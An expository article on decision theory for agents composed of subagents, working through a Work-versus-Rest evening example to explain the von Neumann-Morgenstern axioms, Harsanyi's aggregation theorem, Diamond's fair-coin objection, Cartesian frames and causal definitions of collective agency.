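# Decision theory for agents made of interacting subagents

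## Preferences, axioms and the parts of an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend on what it wants and what it believes. In the broad sense common in economics and philosophy, an agent is anything whose choices one can describe by preferences and beliefs. It is usually a person, but it can be a firm, an animal or a machine. Most of the theory treats the agent as a single unit. But a firm has departments, a committee has members, and many people would describe a half-wasted evening as a conflict between two parts of themselves. Some economists, philosophers and mathematicians build models on this idea. In their models, the choices of a *composite agent* result from the interaction of smaller agents, called its *subagents* or parts, which can have subagents of their own. Which collections of agents should count as one agent is a question in itself. The models differ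 mainly in whether the whole has a *manager*, a single component that decides for the rest or sets the rules under which they decide, or whether the parts merely produce choices that look managed.

The idea has several origins. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied a consumer who makes a plan and later no longer wants to follow it. Other economists then developed models of a divided self, including planner-doer models, in which a far-sighted planner tries to steer short-sighted doers. Heilmann's *Rationality and time* (2010) divides the person by date into a series of connected selves, and interprets the discount factor (the weight a person gives to later benefits) as the degree of connection between them. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, divided the mind by function instead. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky built it from small processes, each mindless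 by itself, and called them "agents", though many of them are too simple to have preferences in the decision theorist's sense. The newest work comes from agent foundations, a field that grew out of AI safety research and studies idealised agents mathematically. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* argued that nobody yet has a good formalism for agents composed of agents, one that would use the same kind of mathematical object for a corporation and for its employees. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) proposed a candidate that represents every agent at every level as a probability distribution over outcomes.

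### An evening with two parts

Suppose a person has a free evening and can spend it working, resting, or half on each. Suppose too that the person has two parts, Work and Rest, and that the parts value the options like this:

| Option | Work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 10 | 0 |
| Resting | 0 | 8 |
| Half-and-half | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are utilities. At the least, they record preferences, which are comparisons between options. Work, for example, likes working best, then half-and-half, then resting. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order mattered, Work's 4 could just as well be a 1 or a 9.

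Lotteries fix the distances between options on a utility scale. A *lottery* is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. If Work is offered a lottery that gives a working evening with probability p and a resting evening otherwise, we can raise p from zero until Work finds the lottery exactly as good as half-and-half. If that happens at p = 0.4, half-and-half is four tenths of the way from resting to working, or 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Similarly, Rest's 3 on a scale from 0 to 8 means that Rest finds half-and-half exactly as good as a 37.5% chance of a full evening's rest, with a working evening otherwise. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this kind of measurement in 1926. It presupposes that the agent values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

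The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Doubling all of Rest's numbers, or adding 100 to each, would not change the preferences they describe, so the table's numbers can't be compared between the two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people who rank the same holidays in the same order and accept the same gambles among them. The top choice may delight one of them and be only the least bad option for the other. Likewise, we can't conclude that Work would gain more from its favourite evening than Rest would from its own just because Work's number is 10 and Rest's is 8.

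The person could instead toss a fair coin to choose between working and resting. Work's expected utility would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and Rest's would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Half-and-half gives them only 4 and 3, so both parts prefer the coin. Rescaling either part's utilities doesn't change this, because the result depends only on each part's own preferences. Work would be indifferent between the compromise and a 40% chance of its best evening, and Rest between the compromise and a 37.5% chance of its best, while the coin gives each a 50% chance. But once the coin lands, one part gets its worst evening and has a strong reason to back out of the deal.

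To get a decision from the table, we need an *aggregation rule*, which turns the subagents' preferences or beliefs into those of the composite agent, or directly into a choice. Even in this small case, the right choice for the evening depends on whether the subagents add up their utilities, bargain, vote, hold vetoes or answer to a manager, and sometimes on whether they can toss a coin.

### Four axioms and a theorem

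In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern explained why an agent should care about expected utility, starting only from the agent's preferences. They put four conditions, or axioms, on its preferences over lotteries.

*Completeness* is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is doubtful that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without breaking the other requirements of rationality.

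*Transitivity* is the axiom that if an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. The classic defence is that people who violate it can lose money. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and yet A to C will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They end up with A again but less money, and the same trades can be repeated any number of times.

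*Continuity* requires that, for any three options ranked from worst to best, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. This means that no outcome is so terrible that even the smallest chance of it spoils a gamble. Many people deny that they would accept any risk of death for ten dollars, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

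*Independence* is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais found a well-known problem with it in the 1950s. In one version, a person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. Option one pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. Option two pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose option one, which is certain to pay. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to option two, because they might end up with nothing anyway and the extra risk seems small. Independence rules out this switch, because tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options both before and after the change, and so cannot affect the preference. Some theorists conclude that people are irrational here,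 others that the axiom is too strong.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero and unit, so if u works, a·u + b also works for any positive a. A result that links a list of axioms to a formula is called a *representation theorem*. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised both directions of this one.

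The proof follows the procedure for finding Work's 4. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace each prize in any lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and the worst. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger overall chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

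Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the probabilities in a lottery are given. In practice they usually aren't, and a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to form an opinion about the weather. To handle such cases, the statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries in 1954 with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. From axioms on preferences among acts, he derived a utility function and a unique probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. The idea is that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. Subagents that satisfy Savage's axioms can therefore disagree both about what they want and about what they expect to happen.

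### Where the axioms go

When a model contains several agents, the theorist has to decide what the axioms apply to. They can apply to the composite agent's choices, so that the person or firm as a whole must satisfy the four axioms, without the theorist specifying how it does so.

Axioms can also apply to the aggregation rule, comparing its outputs for different inputs. For instance, one might require that multiplying all of Rest's utilities by ten leave the chosen evening unchanged, because the new numbers describe the same preferences. Checking such an axiom requires comparing the rule's decisions for at least two tables.

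A single table is enough for axioms that relate the subagents to the composite agent. The best known is the *Pareto condition*, under which the composite agent prefers one option to another if every subagent does. Lee and colleagues use a different condition. They ask whether a subagent's expected welfare is at least as high under the composite's probability distribution as under the subagent's own, so that the subagent loses nothing by joining.

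Axioms that look mild can have strong consequences when combined across levels. Suppose the person with the free evening satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the Pareto condition connects the person to Work and Rest. Both parts prefer the coin to half-and-half, so the person does too. By independence, the coin cannot be better than whichever of working and resting the person ranks higher, because it only replaces half the chance of that evening with something no better. By transitivity, the person ranks either working or resting above half-and-half, so the compromise can never be their first choice. Yet people repeatedly settle for half-and-half without obvious regret. Either one of the assumptions is false of them or the table is missing a part.

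### Choosing as if

If an agent satisfies the axioms, a utility function represents its preferences, but the axioms don't imply that anything inside the agent computes it. Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century theory starts from the utilities of outcomes. Read as an account of a mental process, it has the chooser rate each outcome, multiply each rating by the outcome's probability, add up the results, do the same for every lottery and pick the one with the highest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences, and the utility function is the theorist's summary of them. Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1948 that economists need no more than this. In their view, people behave *as if* they calculated expected utilities, and the theory is good if it predicts their choices, whatever goes on in their heads.

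A composite agent has more internal mechanisms that an observer could confuse. In *Emotion*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes a Work agent that has to hold off Sleep. Work cannot arouse Anger directly, so it switches on a fantasy about a rival, Professor Challenger, and the resulting anger subdues Sleep. The MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of course slides, gives Minsky's general rule for such conflicts: the longer an agent's subordinates fight, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until others take over. The rule describes a mechanism that involves no manager. An observer would see only someone still at a desk at midnight, and would see the same thing if a unified person ranked work above sleep.

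Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views of preferences and beliefs. Behaviourists take them to be ways of redescribing behaviour, while mentalists take them to be real but unobservable, like electrons. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, on the behaviourist side, hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. If they are right, there is no point in asking whether a manager really runs someone's evenings, unless a managed person would at some point choose differently from an unmanaged one.

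Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List add that there is no good reason to limit the evidence to choices permanently, when verbal reports and physiological measurements might also provide some. The reply seems especially strong for theories of subagents, which are about what happens before the choice.

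Philosophers still disagree about whether to interpret preferences as mental states or in terms of choice behaviour. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, favours the mentalist reading for describing how people choose but argues that the behaviourist one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the behavioural reading even for those who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent defences of revealed preference theory, the view that preferences just are patterns of choice. The dispute affects whether the completeness axiom holds. If preference is nothing but choice, completeness holds automatically, since a person who must choose will choose something. But if preference is a judgement,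 an agent may choose between two options without preferring either or judging them equally good, and so may a composite agent whose parts have not agreed.

Dietrich and List reject the radical neuroeconomic programme of explaining behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states, because they think minds and brains belong to different levels of description. On their view, a mentalist can say that subagents such as Work and Rest could be as real as any belief or desire, even if they correspond to no particular piece of brain tissue.

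## When a group of agents counts as one agent

It seems natural to treat Work and Rest as parts of one agent because they share a body, but it is less obvious whether a football team, a firm or a bus full of passengers is an agent. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory answer, but borrows a practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it, ask what it is designed to do, or take the *intentional stance*, which means ascribing beliefs and goals to it and working out what a rational agent would do with them. Kulveit counts a collective as an agent if the intentional stance is useful for predicting what it will do. A corporation usually passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre usually doesn't, because we can predict more from individual shoppers' plans than from any goal we could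 ascribe to the crowd.

Kulveit told Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that the description in terms of beliefs and goals should be short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" replaces a very long physical description of the cat. A collective can pass this test without being powerful. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much. The test also makes agency depend partly on who is describing the system and for what purpose. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, though it does not define a frame exactly.

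Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of such collectives, and places three demands on it:

- It should use the same type of object at every level. Theories of voting fail here, because the voters are agents but the result of the vote is a decision or a contract, which can't go on to vote in a larger body. Lee and colleagues' pooling of probability distributions is one attempt to do better.
- It should be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.
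- Its objects should represent intention, meaning beliefs and goals. These might concern other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

Cults show why conflict between levels is hard to describe. Kulveit thinks that the members of a cult have lost some of their agency to it, even though they approve of what they are doing and their utility functions match the cult's. Comparing utility functions would show no conflict, and a theory that takes the members' present preferences as given cannot describe the loss of agency.

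### Options without goals

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from what agents can do and leaves aside what they want. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of acts open to the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome of each act in each state. It is a decision table whose rows are the agent's acts and whose columns are the possible states of everything else, including other agents.

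Suppose that Work controls the first half of the evening and Rest controls the second, and that each can spend its half working or resting. Work's frame is then:

| | Second half: work | Second half: rest |
|---|---|---|
| **First half: work** | working | half-and-half |
| **First half: rest** | half-and-half | resting |

In Work's frame, Rest's choice is part of the environment. In the person's frame, both choices belong to the agent, so there is one column and a row for each of the four combinations. Two of the rows lead to an evening split evenly between work and rest, and the framework treats them as the same act. The person can therefore pick any of the three evenings. Work can't guarantee any of them. It can only rule out a full evening of rest (by working) or a full evening of work (by resting).

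Garrabrant and colleagues would call Work a *multiplicative subagent* of the person. To get the frame of one team member, we take the team's frame and move the other members' choices into the environment. An *additive subagent* faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. For example, a person who has vowed not to rest all evening is an additive subagent of the same person before the vow. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that we can get any subagent by first removing some of the larger agent's options and then moving some of the remaining choices into the environment.

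Work and the person are both frames, and we could divide Work again in the same way, so the framework uses one type of object at every level. It also captures the fact that a team can often do things that none of its members can do alone. Voting theory usually leaves this out, because it has the members and the group rank the same list of options.

But the table doesn't show which evening Work prefers. It would be the same if Work hated working, or if the two halves of the evening belonged to strangers. Kulveit complains that we can't use these frames to express what it means for a corporation to want loyal employees. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities and utilities to future work, and expect utilities to be easier to add. For now, a Cartesian frame shows what a group could do if its members acted together, but not whether they do.

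### A coin toss with and without intent

A review comment on Kulveit's post adds beliefs and goals in a toy model. An agent makes a decision d, the world is in some state w, and a known process then produces an outcome o, possibly at random. The agent's decision shows *intent* if we can find a belief and a utility function that make it the unique best decision, the one with the highest value of

E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w).

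Here u is the utility function, G is the known process, and ζ(d) is the agent's probability distribution over states of the world if it decides on d. This distribution can vary with d, for instance if the agent thinks somebody is predicting its behaviour. The best decision has to be unique. Otherwise every decision would show intent, because any decision is optimal for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

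To test whether a group counts as one agent, we combine its members' decisions into one joint decision and treat everyone outside the group as part of the world. In the comment's example, two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. The outcome is the pair of faces, and nothing else in the world is uncertain.

Each player's toss shows intent when we consider that player alone. Suppose the first player wants the faces to match, but expects the second to choose tails in response to heads, heads in response to tails, and a toss in response to a toss. Then choosing heads or tails never produces a match, but tossing does half the time, so tossing is the unique best decision. Similar reasoning applies to the second player, who wants the faces to differ and expects to be copied. In both cases, the player's beliefs about the other must vary with the player's own decision. If the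 first player had a fixed belief about the second, tossing would be worth the average of choosing heads and choosing tails, which can't be better than both.

Now consider the players as a group. There is nobody left outside it to have beliefs about, so only the utility function can vary. If both toss, each of the four pairs of faces has probability ¼, and the group's expected utility is

¼ [u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)].

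If both players toss fair coins, the expected utility of this double toss is the average of the utilities of the four definite pairs of choices (HH, HT, TH and TT). An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one definite pair is at least as good as the double toss. No utility function therefore makes the double toss the unique best decision, and the players have no collective intent. If they both choose heads, they do have collective intent, because HH is the unique best decision when we give it a utility of 1 and the other pairs 0. Geometrically, the possible lotteries form a tetrahedron with the four definite pairs at its corners and the double toss at its centre, and a joint decision shows collective intent only if it lies at a corner.

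If nothing outside the person depends on the coin toss between working and resting, the toss fails in the same way, even though both parts prefer it to doing half of each. Choosing to do half of each passes, because it is a separate outcome that some utility function ranks first.

The comment calls the model extremely simplistic, and it certainly counts too many groups as agents. Two strangers in different cities who happen to choose heads and tails pass the test, because some utility function ranks that pair of choices first. They still pass if we add a third stranger who makes a definite choice. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) describes a related problem in logics of group action. In some of these logics, when a group brings something about, so does every larger group that contains it, while in others no larger group does. The paper adds a network of cohesion between the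 members, so that the logic can distinguish a gang from a gang plus a bystander.

Even single systems are easy to interpret as agents. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ascribe a goal and an imagined environment to a system, and ask whether its behaviour maximises the chance of reaching the goal at least once. They prove that every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial, such as a goal that nothing the system does can affect. If the system's behaviour must also be uniquely optimal under the interpretation, all deterministic systems qualify, and no others do. A lone coin-tosser therefore fails this stricter test, although it passes the toy model's. The difference is that the environment in the stricter test responds only to the action the system ends up taking, so it can't reward the decision to toss.

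### Prediction under change

One way to exclude the strangers is to ask how they would behave if circumstances changed. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds its definition on this idea. It starts with a detailed causal model of the members and a simpler model in which a single decision-maker replaces some or all of them. A translation then maps outcomes and interventions in the detailed model to outcomes and interventions in the simple one.

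There are two ways to predict the effect of an intervention. We can intervene on the detailed model, let the members reach an equilibrium and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and work out how the single decision-maker would respond. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if both routes always give the same probabilities. For the group to count as one agent, the single decision-maker must also respond rationally, according to some utility function, whatever the rest of the model does. To exclude agents that are indifferent to everything, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. They proved, under some technical conditions on the translation, that members who never adjust their behaviour to anything can't make up a non-trivial agent. This rules out the strangers who would have chosen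 heads and tails whatever happened.

Their first example comes from machine learning. An *actor-critic* system learns by trial and reward, and has two parts. The critic's objective is to predict accurately the reward that each action will bring. The actor's objective is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective, since the critic meets its objective equally well by correctly predicting a reward of zero or a reward of one. Suppose the first action brings a reward with probability 0.26 and the second with probability 0.66. An accurate critic predicts these numbers, so the actor chooses the second. If we change the environment to make the probabilities 0.74 and 0.34, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the first. A single agent whose goal was the reward would make the same choices. The pair therefore counts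 as an agent with a goal that neither part has, and we can explain its behaviour without a manager that has that goal.

Agents that share a goal may still not count as one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a utility of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, where neither gains by switching alone. The definition doesn't count them as one agent, because the one-agent model leaves out this second equilibrium. If each agent instead assumes that the other will respond to its choice in the best way, the only equilibrium is 1 and 1, and the pair counts as one agent. So whether the parts form one agent can depend on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

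Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group approximates an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose utilities depended on pollution at home and worldwide. Each country set its pollution level by a voting rule. The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function like a citizen's. As a baseline, they predicted that the levels would stay the same.

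| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utilities, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The one-agent model is exactly right here because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each of them. The small error comes from estimating the translation. There is no such proof for the median vote, but the model still predicts it well.

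Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country to decide. Every country then has a manager, but the one-agent model still does worse than the baseline. Some of the error is unavoidable, since the outcome depends heavily on who wins the lottery and even the baseline does badly. The one-agent model also ascribes one fixed set of goals to each country, which doesn't help us predict what the country does if the manager's goals change with every draw.

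This definition largely meets two of Kulveit's demands, since it uses the same kind of causal model at both levels and its agents have goals. It handles conflict between levels less well. The simulated countries have goals about pollution but none about what their citizens want, so the experiment has no counterpart to the cult.

Kulveit sees more promise in *active inference*, a neuroscience theory in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an organism's predictions and its sensory input. The theory represents goals as a kind of belief, which makes it easier to use one type of object throughout. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which several such agents form a larger one, including that they influence each other only through their inputs and outputs. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a school of fish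 as a single agent with a belief about which way the water gets darker, and hypothesises that the school's movements carry out the inference.

It is unclear how often a group of agents can be described as one agent. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) proved that a collective of specially designed agents, taken as a whole, performs a recognisable form of inference, but the result no longer held after simple changes to the agents or their interactions.

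### Are the parts of a mind agents?

All these definitions assume that the parts are agents and specify when the whole is one too. That assumption is reasonable for a firm, since nobody doubts that its employees have beliefs and goals, but it is doubtful for a mind. One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that a composite of several agents is a very poor model of a human mind. The commenter wrote that the idea has been around since Minsky but is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and is not very useful. The commenter expects the model to fit the first general AI systems poorly too, because their components will differ in abilities and tendencies without behaving much like agents.

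Kulveit had argued earlier in the exchange that it is reasonable to model a single mind as a composite, and that a mathematical theory of such composites would help to specify how a mind's values should change over time. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit mentions, as an example, wanting to reduce the risks of advanced AI, drink good tea and spend time with a partner. If we treat each desire as a part of the mind, we can distinguish a mind in which one part suppresses the others from a mind in which every part benefits from belonging to the whole.

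This shows that the model gives us a vocabulary for inner conflict, but the objection is about prediction, which is also the standard in Kulveit's own test. A person can want both tea and a safer world without either desire having beliefs or making choices. Work would count as an agent only if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helped us predict the person's evenings better than saying that the person wants both to work and to rest. Kulveit's examples don't include such a prediction.

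## Adding up the parts' utilities

The obvious way to get a decision from the evening table is to add up the numbers in each row. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to add utilities, even though the arbitrary zero and unit of each part's scale may make this seem pointless. He argued that, under a few mild-looking assumptions, a composite agent must choose as if it multiplied each part's utilities by a fixed weight and added up the results. Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members, but the mathematics works for any whole and its parts. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests that it might also apply to a family, the European Union, or a person deciding on behalf of their future selves.

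### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the composite agent and its parts all have preferences over the same lotteries, with the same probabilities. (The theorem does not extend to cases where the parts form their own beliefs, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain.) Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each part satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so it has a utility function uᵢ.
- The composite agent satisfies them too, so it has a utility function U.
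- If every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the composite agent. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that there are numbers c and w₁, …, wₙ such that

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The constant c makes no difference to any choice, so only the weights matter.

We can see why with the two parts of the evening example, Work and Rest. Any lottery gives Work some expected utility x and Rest some expected utility y, so we can plot it as a point (x, y). By Pareto indifference, two lotteries at the same point are equally good for the person, so the person's utility depends only on the point. If a fair coin chooses between two lotteries, the coin toss lies halfway between their points, because Work and Rest both maximise expected utility. The person also maximises expected utility, so the value of the coin toss to the person is halfway between the values of the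 two lotteries. The same reasoning applies to biased coins, which give the other points on the line between the two lotteries. The person's utility therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line, so it must have the form c + w₁x + w₂y.

Pareto indifference ensures that the person's utility depends only on the parts' utilities, and the axioms ensure that this dependence is linear. If a manager inside the person had a wish of its own, such as to save electricity, the person could prefer one lottery to another even when Work and Rest were indifferent between them, which would violate Pareto indifference. Hänni suspects that human minds do have some preferences that they don't hold on behalf of any part.

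Pareto indifference doesn't prevent negative weights. As Hänni points out, an agent satisfies it even if its utility is minus the sum of its parts' utilities. In the evening example, weights of −4/9 for Work and −5/9 for Rest describe a person who likes half-and-half best, even though both parts would rather toss a coin. To exclude negative weights, we need the stronger assumption that if every part finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the composite agent. This still allows a weight of zero for Rest, in which case Work decides everything and is in effect the manager. To make all the weights positive, we also have to assume that the composite agent strictly prefers the first lottery if at least one part does.

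*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains that Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one individual can be combined with any outcome for another. The assumption fails in the evening table, where no evening gives both parts what they like best. Later proofs don't need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. For instance, if Work and Rest had the same preferences, we could divide the weight between them in any way.

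The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* accepts the proof but argues that it makes a strong assumption look harmless. Its example is a holiday whose value depends only on how far away it is and how long it lasts. Suppose a travel agency sells lotteries over holidays, and we define a lottery's remoteness and duration as the averages over its prizes. If we value lotteries at their expected value, the same mathematics implies that a holiday's value is a weighted sum of remoteness and duration. But we could measure remoteness in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, and the value can't be linear in both.

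This analogy does not hold for agents. A trip of 5,000 kilometres need not be as good as a coin toss between 10,000 kilometres and staying at home. Work's utility scale, however, comes from Work's attitude to gambles, so two lotteries with the same expected utility are equally good for Work. If they are also equally good for Rest, it is at least plausible that the person should be indifferent between them.

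Still, the post is right that this is a demanding assumption. Suppose there are two more possible evenings, a blissful one worth 10 to Work and 8 to Rest, and a wretched one worth 0 to both. A coin toss between these has expected utilities of 5 for Work and 4 for Rest, and so does a coin toss between working and resting. The person must therefore be indifferent between the two tosses, even though the first makes both parts happy or both miserable and the second always satisfies exactly one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this kind of equivalence as a step in their proof, but anyone who cares about equality between the parts may want to reject it.

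### The evening as a weighted sum

With equal weights, working scores 10, resting 8 and half-and-half 7, so the person works. If Work's weight is w and Rest's is 1 − w, working is worth 10w, resting 8(1 − w), half-and-half 3 + w, and the coin toss 4 + w.

| Work's weight | Working | Resting | Half-and-half | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 4/9 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 3.44 | 4.44 |
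| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Half-and-half beats working only if w is below 1/3 and beats resting only if w is above 5/9, so no weights make it the best option. The coin toss can at best tie with working and resting, which happens only when w is exactly 4/9. At any other w, the person spends the whole evening on one thing, and a tiny increase in w from just below 4/9 to just above it switches them from resting to working.

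The theorem allows some compromises. If half-and-half were worth 6 to Work and 4 to Rest, the person would choose it for any w between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Diamond's case for a fair coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a composite agent should sometimes prefer to toss a coin. Suppose a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to the first person or toss a fair coin to decide. If the government is indifferent about who gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between these two options as well. Many people would say the coin is better because it gives both people a fair chance.

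Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what happens if we side with Diamond. They kept the axioms for individuals but dropped independence for society. In its place they put two weaker assumptions for cases where society finds two lotteries equally good:

- A 30–70 gamble between them is as good as a 70–30 gamble, and likewise for other odds.
- If some individual prefers one of the lotteries and another individual prefers the other, an even gamble between them is better than either.

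Together with continuity and a strong Pareto condition, these assumptions hold exactly when society maximises a certain kind of quadratic function, which can include squares and products of the individuals' utilities as well as the utilities themselves. A simple case is to multiply the utilities. In the evening example, working and resting then each score 0, half-and-half scores 4 × 3 = 12, and the coin toss scores 5 × 4 = 20. The person would therefore choose the coin toss, or half-and-half if they had no coin or didn't trust themselves to obey it. Unlike a sum, a product can rank the options differently depending on where we put the zero of each scale. Nash's bargaining solution avoids this problem by measuring utilities from the disagreement point.

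One reply to Diamond is that an agent who likes coin tosses would never stop tossing. Once the coin has landed in favour of Work, the person can either work, which scores 0, or toss again, which scores 20. Epstein and Segal answer that a second toss looks attractive only if we ignore the first. Rest already had its chance in that toss, so it no longer has an equal claim.

They illustrate this with two people who toss a coin for a single unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and plan to take one unit of money each. The first unit of money is worth 2 to each person, and a second would add 1. After the toss, the winner would have a utility of 12 and the loser 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would leave the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, with a product of 30, so a society that maximized the product afresh after the toss would break its promise. If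 society instead takes into account what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, the formula becomes u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where the winner is person 1. The original plan then scores 172, and giving the loser both units scores 156.

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that an official lottery is no fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal largely agree, because on their view nature's lottery makes a second one unnecessary. They add that the weighted sum has odd consequences here. If organ swaps were free and safe and somebody's organ failed, society could leave things as they are or draw lots to choose a healthy person who must swap with the patient. A society that adds up utilities would be indifferent between the two, while one that follows Epstein and Segal would refuse the second lottery.

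They therefore have a consistent alternative to Harsanyi's sum, but it requires the composite agent to base its choices partly on things that might have happened and didn't. They find this much more reasonable for a society than for an individual. How reasonable it is for subagents depends on whether we think of Rest as something like a citizen, with a claim to a fair chance, or as one of the person's wishes.

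### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem is about von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent how people rank gambles but don't necessarily measure how well off they are.

Suppose, for example, a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have five units of welfare each with one in which one person has ten and the other none. Total welfare is the same, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first outcome and about 3.2 in the second. So adding up utilities gives priority to those who are worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs a further premise, that utility rises in proportion to welfare.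 But they think the theorem is important even without this premise, because it ties our attitude to inequality between people to our attitude to risk within one life.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, nobody had a precise scale of welfare for utility to differ from. Calling one cubic box "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the width or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people could say that one life was better than another without having settled what it meant for it to be twice as good. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose a scale on which the utilitarian claim comes out true, much as physicists had to decide whether "mass" meant rest mass or relativistic mass. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other possible scales, such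 as one that counts how many years in one condition are worth a year in another. Greaves's argument therefore shows only that Harsanyi's scale is permissible.

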